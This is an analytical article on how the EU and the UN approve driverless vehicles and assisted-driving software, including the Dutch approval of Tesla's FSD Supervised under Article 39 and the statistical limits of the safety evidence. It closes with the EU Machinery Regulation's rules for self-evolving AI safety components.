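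The manufacturer must identify the traffic scenarios relevant to the vehicle. Nominal scenarios cover ordinary traffic, critical scenarios include rare events and difficult conditions such as low sun glaring into a camera, and failure scenarios start with a broken component. Some scenarios have numerical requirements. In town and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist who is crossing at up to 15 km/h. This is stricter than UN Regulation 152, which requires emergency braking systems to avoid the pedestrian only at vehicle speeds up to 40 km/h. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A shuttle travelling at 50 km/h could therefore comply even if it hit a child who ran out from behind a parked van, as long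 as it had slowed to 30 km/h before the impact.

The maker generates the remaining scenarios from experts' knowledge of hazards or from recorded traffic, and documents its method. It should not limit the scenarios to values already observed. The authority then spot-checks whether the maker's reasoning is understandable and logical, whether the maker has put it into practice, and whether the tests cover enough.

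The maker may use simulation to run thousands of variants of each scenario after showing that the simulator is credible. Engineers compare its results with physical tests, document where the comparison data came from, list the situations in which the simulator is not valid, and estimate the uncertainty of its results. If the uncertainty is large, they have to add a safety margin. They record all this in a "simulation handbook", which the authority may check by running its own physical tests. A simulator's credibility depends on what it is used for. For example, a simulator that predicts braking distances to within a few centimetres may be useless for testing a camera in rain if it doesn't model drops on the lens.

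An authority must carry out or witness tests on a track and on real roads, and may not base an approval on simulation alone. On the track, the vehicle has to stop for dummies of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, including when objects such as a ball or a shopping bag are nearby. It must also not brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch, so a vehicle that stops for everything would fail. Road tests cover junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and signals from police officers. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder to tune the vehicle to the test. Testers also simulate faults in individual units. The maker has to satisfy the authority about untested conditions through its documentation.

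After approval, the manufacturer must report on its vehicles in service. It must notify the authorities and the Commission without delay of any collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, triggers an airbag or causes damage above a threshold. It has one month to report certain other problems, such as driving outside the operational design domain. Every year it must show that the fleet performs consistently with the assessment made before approval.

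### The limit on numbers

The EU has so far approved driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme, which allows no more than 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year EU-wide. The Commission had planned to adopt requirements for unlimited series by July 2024. It began in March 2026 with automated valet parking, where the driver gets out and the car parks itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements and tests for this use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), which took effect on 22 June, made cars with automated valet parking eligible for whole-vehicle approval in unlimited numbers, while shuttles and robotaxis remain under the small-series limit.

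During automated parking, the car may not exceed 30 km/h. Because it can stop within a few metres at that speed, the European Commission requires it to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the basic tests use an object of that size. An authority that thinks this object is too large has to ask for more tests.

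### What it would take to show 10⁻⁷

Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, the levels of risk that its tests and analyses must confirm. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. This figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

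To show this rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, the maker would need about 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a fatal accident. A hundred shuttles running day and night would take 34 years. At an average of 20 km/h they would cover 600 million kilometres.

Even a good system could fail this test. If a shuttle's true rate of fatal accidents is exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without one. A shuttle ten times safer has a 74% chance. After one fatal accident, the testers need about 47 million hours in total instead of 30 million. The formula counts accidents, and showing the rate of deaths takes even longer because a single shuttle crash can kill several people.

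These numbers are a hundred times smaller than the equivalent for a catastrophic failure in aviation, and a large operator could reach them. A fleet of 5,000 vehicles driving 16 hours a day would log 30 million hours in about a year. But the operator could collect those hours only after deployment, and a new type limited to 1,500 registrations a year would need more than three years to build up such a fleet in the EU. Hours driven elsewhere count for less, because a good record on wide American suburban streets is weak evidence of safety in a medieval town centre.

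The regulation also requires the maker to show that risk does not increase in any safety-relevant scenario, so the maker cannot offset more deaths at junctions with fewer on straight roads. This is a good rule, but it increases the amount of driving needed for statistical evidence. If junctions account for a tenth of the permitted risk, their limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the maker needs 300 million hours. In practice, 10⁻⁷ per hour can only be a target for design and analysis, which the maker has to support with reasoning about what causes accidents.

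### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by faults. But a working camera can still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Such hazards can arise when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation, or when a person misuses the system in a way the maker could have foreseen.

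Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they look for the triggering condition, such as low sun behind an oncoming motorcycle, and then improve the design or restrict the conditions of use. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving on public roads, varying simulations at random and studying accidents. They then have to argue that few enough of these scenarios remain.

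That last argument is hard to make. If testers drive for 10,000 hours and find no new triggering condition, they can say with 95% confidence only that new ones turn up no more than about three times per 10,000 hours. That limit is 3,000 times the rate in the Commission's footnote. Most new triggering conditions would not kill anyone, but the maker also has to show this.

The European Commission adopted the same division in Regulation 2022/1426, which defines functional safety in terms of malfunctions, and "operational safety" in terms of missed detections, fog, shadows and foreseeable misuse. Assessors must be competent in both ISO 26262 and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. Manufacturers must address both types of hazard, but the regulation does not require them to follow either standard.

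The regulation covers machine learning in much less detail. It sets detailed requirements for the data that makers use to validate a simulator, but not for the data they use to train the driving network. Its one provision on learning algorithms requires makers to document the data processing if the system learns continuously.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, partly fills this gap. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard, and it adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that use AI. Its steps for requirements, data and verification resemble those of EASA's learning assurance. Engineers also monitor the model in use and write an assurance argument for it that fits into the safety case for the whole vehicle. For the shuttle, engineers would need evidence for the assumption that the recordings cover the vehicles on this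 route, such as a count of motorcycles at 122 metres in each kind of light, though the specification does not set how many are enough.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments on automated driving. One is UN Regulation 185, which falls under the same 1958 treaty as UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt the global regulation, and may set stricter rules, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley.

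Both instruments give the safety case a more central place than the EU's rules do. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley found only qualitative requirements for driving in the draft global regulation, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The draft has no equivalent of the EU's figures for pedestrians and cyclists. The general benchmark is performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

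The UN rules also extend beyond fixed areas, fixed routes and car parks. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions everything from motorways to complex city traffic. The forum amended around 90 existing regulations at the same time so that they also work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the experts who prepared these amendments thought urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own vehicle category.

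The new regulation is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027. Authorities will probably have to start applying it without agreed guidance on how to interpret it, because the forum will not vote on the guidance document before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

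The EU supported both instruments, and the March 2026 amendment to its own rules brought several definitions closer to the UN's. How Regulation 185 will enter EU law is still undecided. The EU has made some UN regulations compulsory, including the one on automated lane keeping, and accepts others as equivalent to its own requirements. In the delegated act on valet parking, the European Commission also added UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, to the list of requirements for vehicles in unlimited series. Regulation 185 is not on that list and presumably needs a similar step before a carmaker can use it to sell driverless cars in the EU in unlimited numbers.

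### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

A safety case starts from the conclusion that the vehicle is safe, and the people who write it usually want to sell the vehicle. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that those involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed serious dangers.

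The usual remedy is to search for counter-evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers on assurance methods, want engineers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to resolve each one. A defeater for the shuttle might be that at dusk the single headlight of a motorcycle 122 metres away merges with the headlights of the car behind it. People who did not design the detector would stage that situation and record the result in the safety case, even if it does not suit the maker.

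This can work if those people have the time, money and standing to delay a launch. The EU's rules help a little by letting the authority choose test parameters, but they do not require the maker to appoint anyone to look for flaws in its safety case. At the UN, SAE International has proposed guidance that would require a maker to analyse the root cause of any collision during its road tests and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the cause, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This would at least stop makers from leaving out the evidence that is hardest to explain away. Makers also want to pass fixed tests, but they do not choose what those tests cover.

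### No agreed measure of unreasonable risk

Both the EU and the UN rules require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk". The European Commission defines this as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. For acceptance criteria, the Commission also refers to vehicles that people drive "competently and carefully", which is close to the UN's benchmark. These two standards differ because accident statistics for manually driven vehicles include drunk and exhausted drivers, so an automated shuttle could be safer than the average manually driven vehicle but less safe than one driven by a sober professional.

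The UN's experts have not resolved this. Under SAE's suggested wording for the guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk, which is circular. The experts also acknowledge that no single item can robustly document how well the tests cover the conditions of use, and they have listed the safety case requirements among the provisions to amend or improve.

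Defenders of the approach can argue that one number could not sensibly apply to both a shuttle at 20 km/h and a lorry on a motorway, and that requiring a maker to state and justify its own criterion opens that criterion to challenge. That is a fair case for having no single number, but it is weaker as a case for having no common method for choosing one. Without a common method, two authorities could accept quite different levels of risk, and an EU approval from the more lenient one would ordinarily be valid throughout the Union. Member states can still regulate how fully automated vehicles operate on their roads, so a city shuttle may face local conditions.

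### Depending on the maker's data

The manufacturer supplies most of the evidence. It selects many of the scenarios, runs the simulator and collects the data from vehicles in service. It can keep its detailed hazard analysis on its premises, where the authority may inspect it. An assessor who visits for a few days is unlikely to know the system as well as the engineers who spent years on it.

The authority may test any performance requirement itself, ask for the data behind an in-service report, and withdraw the certificate for the safety management system. The vehicle must record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures, and the data must be protected against tampering. On cars and vans, the data must also survive a severe crash. These measures make it difficult to hide a serious accident. They are less useful for catching an honest mistake in the maker's choice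 of scenarios, because there is no data from situations the vehicle has never met.

In-service monitoring is meant to catch problems missed before approval. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, describes the UN rules as a beginning, not a definitive validation, and expects the true test to come from experience on the road. That experience is slow to reveal a high rate of fatal accidents. If a maker put 1,500 shuttles into service for ten hours a day each, they would complete about 5.5 million hours in a year. Even if their rate of fatal accidents were three times the Commission's figure, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of no fatal accidents that year.

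Minor collisions and near misses are far more frequent than fatal accidents and could give an earlier warning, although the maker would need evidence that they predict fatal accidents. The EU's definition of a non-critical occurrence includes emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, but its list of what makers must report has no separate entry for them. Adding one would be a simple improvement. The limit of 1,500 registrations a year restricts how many people are exposed to a vehicle type whose risk nobody has yet measured, but it also slows the measurement.

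## Equivalent safety and the Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised does most of the driving in cities and on motorways, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, including the cap on registrations, therefore do not apply to it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the software on 10 April 2026, and by mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had it.

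The system is end-to-end, meaning that one large trained model turns sensor input directly into control commands. Europe's rules for driver assistance don't fit such a model well. RDW therefore used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which allows an authority to approve technology that breaks existing rules if the maker proves "at least an equivalent level of safety".

### What Article 39 requires

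The European Union set three conditions for such an approval:

1. The maker explains in its application why the new technology is incompatible with one or more existing rules.
2. It describes the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure at least the level of protection that those rules provide.
3. It presents test descriptions and results that prove this.

Equivalent safety is judged against the requirements from which the maker wants an exemption. Suppose a rule requires a warning whenever the driver's hands leave the wheel, and a maker wants to use a camera that watches the driver's eyes instead. The maker has to show that drivers with the camera are at least as ready to intervene as drivers who get the warning. It does not have to show that the car is safer than one with no assistance.

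This is harder to apply when the rule is a numerical limit. If a rule caps how sharply a system may steer, for example, probably nobody has measured how many crashes the cap prevents, so the maker has no figure to match. Article 39 does not prescribe a measure of safety, a level of confidence or a minimum amount of testing, so the approval authority has to choose them.

The authority can first grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and must send the file to the European Commission and the other member states without delay. Other authorities may accept the provisional approval in writing for their own territory. The approval becomes valid throughout the EU only if the Commission authorises it after a vote in a committee of member states. According to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), the vote requires the support of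 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Commission may attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least 36 months.

RDW points out that Ford obtained an Article 39 approval before Tesla did, for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. City streets are much harder, because the system has to deal with cyclists, pedestrians and junctions.

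### Why end-to-end models do not fit UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which do part of the driving while a person does the rest and supervises. UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the world forum on vehicle rules, intended the requirements to be technology-neutral. *ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), nevertheless concludes that end-to-end models cannot fully meet the current rules, for two reasons.

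One problem with end-to-end driving models is that engineers sometimes cannot practically hold them to specific limits. A conventional system has separate software for sensing, planning and acting. A programmer can write a limit into the planning software, such as not starting a lane change unless the car behind is at least three seconds away, and a reviewer can find it there. An end-to-end model has no separate planning software. It learns from examples when to change lanes, and may leave at least three seconds nearly every time but occasionally only 2.7.

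Engineers could add conventional code that blocks any command that breaks a limit. This works well for some limits, probably including top speed. For others, the block may itself be dangerous, as when a car has to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. The officials' argument, qualified by the word "sometimes", therefore supports exemptions from particular requirements but not from the regulation as a whole.

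Their other reason is that traditional tests assume repeatability. With an end-to-end model, a slight change in the light or in the position of another car may lead to a different manoeuvre, so one pass is weak evidence about the next run. At 95% confidence, ten passes in ten runs show only that the car fails less than about 26% of the time. It takes roughly 300 passes without a failure to bring that limit below 1%. This is a good reason for more test runs, but it applies to any system with a trained detector, including the emergency braking cameras that authorities already approve after a handful of runs.

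The UN's experts are changing the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they sent amendments to a vote in June 2026. The amendments would widen the scope for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. Norway's representative was concerned that these additions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, told RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that Tesla's system appeared to go beyond even the amended rules.

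### How RDW assesses a system under Article 39

Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe a procedure much like the EU's for driverless vehicles. RDW first compares the technology with the existing rules and defines which exemptions it needs. These exemptions determine what the maker has to prove, since every requirement without an exemption still applies as usual.

RDW then audits the maker's safety management system across the whole company, and assesses its safety concept and its simulator.

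Track tests come next. The officials distinguish between a test case and the intention behind it. The three-second limit on lane changes, for example, would exist so that the driver behind does not have to brake hard. If a maker is exempt from the limit, testers can measure how hard that driver has to brake.

On public roads, the car takes what the officials call a "driving behaviour exam", and the evidence has to be statistically relevant. An examiner who watches a learner drive well for an hour can assume the learner would also handle most situations that did not come up, because people's driving skills usually carry over from one street to another. There is less reason to assume this of a trained model, so its exam has to cover many more situations.

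RDW reviews the safety concept again in light of the results and then decides whether to approve the system. After approval, the maker reports on the system's performance in service, with specific monitoring for each exemption. RDW and the maker must also assess whether a software update affects the exemptions. For now, RDW has increased Tesla's reporting frequency from once a year to once a month.

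The driverless rules contain some fixed figures, such as the speed up to which a vehicle must avoid hitting a crossing pedestrian. But under Article 39, the exempted requirements no longer apply, and the authority has to work out with the maker what evidence can replace them. Gouweleeuw and Mostert recommend starting close collaboration as early as possible. That is sensible because only the maker has most of the data, but it makes the authority's independence very important.

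### What the test results and mileage can show

RDW assessed Tesla's system for more than 18 months and summarised its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after the Dutch parliament discussed the approval on 16 June 2026. The last column of the table applies the 95% shortcut (three divided by the exposure), assuming nothing went wrong.

| Evidence | Amount | Failure rate that zero failures would rule out |
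|---|---|---|
| RDW's own test runs | More than 1,000 | Above 3 per 1,000 runs |
| Testing on tracks and public roads | More than 3,000 hours | Above 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Driving data from Europe | 1.8 million km | Above 1 per 600,000 km |
| Dutch roads from April to June 2026 | About 24 million km | Above 1 per 8 million km |

RDW's statement that there were no relevant incidents covers only the Dutch roads. RDW has not published how many of the 1,000 runs the car failed, or what counted as a failure. The runs were also spread over many situations. If there were 50 situations with 20 runs each, the car could pass every run and still have a failure rate of up to about 14% in any one situation.

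Test vehicles with the system drove the 1.8 million km in Europe, and RDW used the data. RDW's own testing cannot account for all of that distance, because covering it in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. RDW reports that it checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data, and that its own experts independently reviewed the statistics.

The 24 million km are too few to support strong conclusions about deaths. In recent years, 650 to 700 people a year have died on Dutch roads, where motor vehicles cover about 140 billion km annually. That is about one death per 200 million km, and some of those deaths involved no car. The record rules out only rates above one death per 8 million km, so it is compatible with a rate 25 times the Dutch average.

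A system as dangerous as average Dutch traffic would have an 89% chance of driving 24 million km without a death. One ten times as dangerous would still have a 30% chance. Tesla's customers would have to drive 600 million km without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the system is no worse than average. That would take between four and five years at the pace of the first ten weeks.

The record could be more informative about less serious crashes, which are far more common. If "relevant incidents" included every crash with an injury, 24 million km without one would be fairly good evidence. But RDW's explanation does not define the term or specify whether the system was switched on for the whole distance, which averages only 600 km per car.

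Every car also had a driver, so the record reflects the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and drivers catch all but one in 10,000 of them. The cars would then crash once every 100 million km on average, and the chance of no crash in 24 million km would be 79%. If drivers became less watchful and missed one mistake in 1,000, the same software would lead to a crash every 10 million km.

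It is right to judge a driver assistance system together with its driver, because that is how people will use it. But the result does not apply to a car without a driver. In the example, the software on its own would crash every 10,000 km. This matters because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts in April that the company would seek approval for driverless taxis in Europe after this approval, according to Reuters.

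### Safer than what?

In April, RDW stated that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it described the system as "at least as safe" as the others. The June wording is closer to Article 39, and a claim of equivalence needs less evidence than a claim of superiority.

Both statements compare the system with other assistance systems, not with ordinary driving. ETSC cites American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than features the EU already requires, such as emergency braking. If that is right, a system could be as safe as all its competitors and still prevent no additional crashes. RDW also maintains that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". This is a stronger claim, and ETSC has asked for the evidence behind it.

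In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC (2026) argued that a country should accept the approval only if someone independent has shown that the system improves safety and adds no new risks. The demand for an improvement goes beyond Article 39, which does not require one. The demand about new risks is closer to the legal test. A system that watches drivers more strictly but also crosses solid lines by itself, as Dutch drivers have filmed Tesla's doing, may reduce one risk while adding another. RDW would have to show that the reduction is at least as large as the added risk.

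ETSC worries most about overreliance. The better a system appears to drive, the less attention people give it. On 31 March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. A test driver on a track is alert and expects something to happen, whereas an owner may have had six months of uneventful commuting. ETSC therefore asked how RDW had assessed misuse over days, weeks and months. The monthly reports could eventually show such misuse, but tests before approval are unlikely to.

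RDW has answered concerns about American crashes and investigations by saying that the European and American versions of the software differ and are not directly comparable. This may well be true, but then good results from American roads are not evidence for the European version either.

### Test drivers and stand-in measures

Tesla used American figures when it approached European regulators. Reuters found problems with them, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026). Tesla had compared the rate of FSD crashes serious enough to trigger an airbag with a national rate that included minor crashes. It had also compared its own cars with an American fleet more than 12 years old on average, without allowing for newer cars being safer anyway.

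RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, and the Dutch infrastructure minister had denied this earlier the same week, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW says it did not rely on those statistics. Instead, it compared data from test vehicles with the system to data from the newest Teslas without it, which meet European safety rules. Using the newest Teslas accounts for differences in the cars' age.

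RDW's comparison may not account for differences between the drivers. In October 2026, seven traffic safety researchers examined a separate European study by Tesla for a Reuters report, which appears in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla's professional engineering drivers used the system in that study, while ordinary owners drove the comparison cars. Engineers paid to watch for mistakes will probably catch more of them than owners will. If professional engineering drivers also drove the test vehicles in RDW's comparison, some of the measured difference is due to them.

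The samples in Tesla's study were also very unequal, with tens or hundreds of thousands of miles driven with the system on and hundreds of millions driven manually. The researchers concluded that the distance with the system on was too short to compare crash rates. RDW's 1.8 million km is longer, but at the Dutch average of one death per 200 million km, about 0.01 deaths would be expected over that distance, so finding none is almost no evidence about the system's fatality rate.

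Tesla instead used stand-in measures: honking, infrequent use of the indicators, hard acceleration and braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering. Like near misses, these events are far more common than crashes, but they are useful only if they predict crashes. The researchers thought that honking and indicator use were poor signs of danger. Hard braking is a better one, but its relation to crash rates is also not well established.

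Comparing people and software on these measures is also difficult. Software that signals before every turn gets a perfect score for its indicators whether or not it detects a cyclist beside it, while a person who forgets to signal on an empty road gets a worse score without having endangered anyone. All seven researchers said the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

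RDW has not published the measures it used, and it may have found better ones than those the researchers criticise, so it is unclear how far this criticism applies to its decision. A reader would have to check this before accepting that the system is equivalent, but nobody outside the authorities can do so.

### Secrecy and pressure on the regulator

According to *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026), RDW told Reuters that publishing details of its evaluation would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024, but RDW says the decision was its own. Six other European regulators, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release test data, even data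 they received from RDW.

Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, thinks the tests and the analysis should be public. Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold the model's design or training, but a much weaker reason to withhold the test situations, pass marks and number of failures. A competitor could not build a driving system from knowing, for example, that Tesla's had stopped for a dummy in 19 of 20 runs. The other member states get a file from RDW, so some outside checks are possible, but their authorities rely heavily on the Dutch work and did not do most of the tests themselves.

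*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes correspondence obtained by Reuters that makes this more serious. In November 2024, a Tesla employee wrote that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical", and that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of RDW by whether it met the date. In April 2025, Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work and threatened to withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. European authorities charge carmakers for their reviews, so a dispute over the bill also concerns how thorough the review should be. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort".

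Tesla also argued that RDW should accept its test reports without sending an inspector to witness the tests, and RDW offered to follow some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to go too deep into technical details and did not question the quality of the process. This concession is worrying for an end-to-end model, because an update can change the driving in ways that nobody can trace to a particular function.

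RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers' systems objectively and independently, and that contact with manufacturers is routine. The emails don't show that RDW dropped a test the car would have failed, and remote witnessing can be adequate. Still, five experts on automated vehicle regulation who read the exchanges for Reuters were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW could best address their concerns by publishing its results.

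### Doubts in other countries

Software that meets the equivalent-safety standard on Dutch roads may not meet it in Lapland. In January 2026, a Finnish official, Jukka Juhola, asked other regulators whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads with a limit of 80 km/h. Nordic regulators also raised questions about moose. RDW reports tests in extreme weather and data from elsewhere in Europe, but has not published how much of either involved ice.

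Other regulators were concerned that drivers could get round the measures against phone use, and that the name "Full Self-Driving" might mislead people. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" that the system was allowed to speed. But a Danish regulator wrote that the cars had done very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one was impressed by how the system performed around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. A few good drives are some evidence that a system can handle difficult traffic, but weaker evidence that it rarely fails there.

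Tesla has since given way on two of these points. It now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. In November, it also cut the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum fell from 75 to 55 km/h, which almost halves the energy of an impact. The change helps only where the system reads the limit correctly, and Claims Journal reported in September that a Belgian safety group had found it often misreads limits. If it reads a 50 km/h limit as 70, the new margin still allows 77 km/h.

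The original margin is hard to reconcile with RDW's case for exemptions. Tesla was evidently able to lower it within months of the approval, even if end-to-end models are difficult to hold to precise limits.

### The vote in December 2026

Lithuania was the first member state to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark had joined them by 12 June, and the Czech Republic by October. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counts 12 of the 27 member states as supporting Tesla after Italy's endorsement in November, three short of the 15 it needs.

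That count leaves out the population threshold, and a country that has recognised the approval does not have to vote for it. The Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium, Denmark, the Czech Republic and Italy together have about a quarter of the EU's population. Germany would add nearly a fifth, and its transport minister supports a fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Even with Germany, Tesla would need states with roughly another fifth of the population.

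The committee has discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Faisal (2026) reported in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the next meeting, rescheduled twice, is on 15 December, and that the draft agenda lists a possible vote for the first time. According to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission wants further safety changes before it authorises the system.

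If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. Cars built before then may still be sold in the countries that accepted the approval, and Article 39 does not require the system to be switched off in cars already on the road. If the Commission authorises the system, it must also start adapting the rules to the technology, including by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171.

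An authorisation would also shift the burden of proof to countries that have doubts. Today, such a country can decline to accept the Dutch approval. After an authorisation, it would have to use the safeguard clauses in the current text of the regulation (European Union, 2024). Its market surveillance authority would need sufficient reason to believe that the system presents a serious risk or breaks the rules. The authority would then have to evaluate the system and normally give Tesla a chance to correct the problem before restricting sales. If another member state or the Commission objected within a month, the Commission would decide, and could order the country to lift the restriction.

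To make such a case, the country would need good information about crashes. Europe has no independent body that investigates crashes across borders, as ETSC told the ministers. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there.

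## Safety components and self-evolving behaviour in machinery

The maker of a warehouse robot can usually declare, without an outside check, that the robot complies with the law. Two legal terms, "safety component" and "self-evolving behaviour", mainly determine whether an AI model inside the robot gets an independent check. EU lawmakers changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026, but they have never defined self-evolving behaviour.

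### Who checks which machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I lists products with a serious potential risk, and a product's place in the list determines who assesses it before sale.

| Place in Annex I | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts, some safety systems that use machine learning | Always a notified body |
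| Part B | Portable chainsaws, protective devices that detect people | The maker alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, otherwise a notified body |
| Not listed | Most other machines, including mobile robots | The maker alone |

Two of the six entries in Part A concern AI. One covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines whose embedded systems of this kind have not been sold separately. For these machines, the notified body examines only the embedded system and leaves the rest of the machine to the maker.

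Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is a part or a piece of software that a company sells separately to perform a safety function. It qualifies only if its failure would endanger people and the machine could run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. For example, a camera that stops a robot when someone comes too close is a safety component if a sensor company sells it separately, but an embedded system if the robot's maker develops it for its own robots.

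A product with a serious potential risk belongs in Part A if, for example, no harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements, or the existing ways of assessing its risks are uncertain because the technology is new. Both reasons apply to trained models. In effect, lawmakers accepted an assurance gap existed and so required an outside check.

The maker of a Part A product can choose between three procedures. In the first, a notified body examines a sample of the design, and the maker then controls its own production. In the second, the notified body assesses the maker's whole quality system. In the third, it examines every unit, which makes sense for a one-off production line but hardly for a camera that sells in thousands.

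### What the law requires of self-evolving machines

Several of the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation deal with self-evolving behaviour. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the maker intended. If the machine is also designed to work with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep this data available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also respond suitably to people, for example with words or gestures, and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

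Other requirements apply to every machine. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For five years, a log must show which versions of the safety software have been uploaded.

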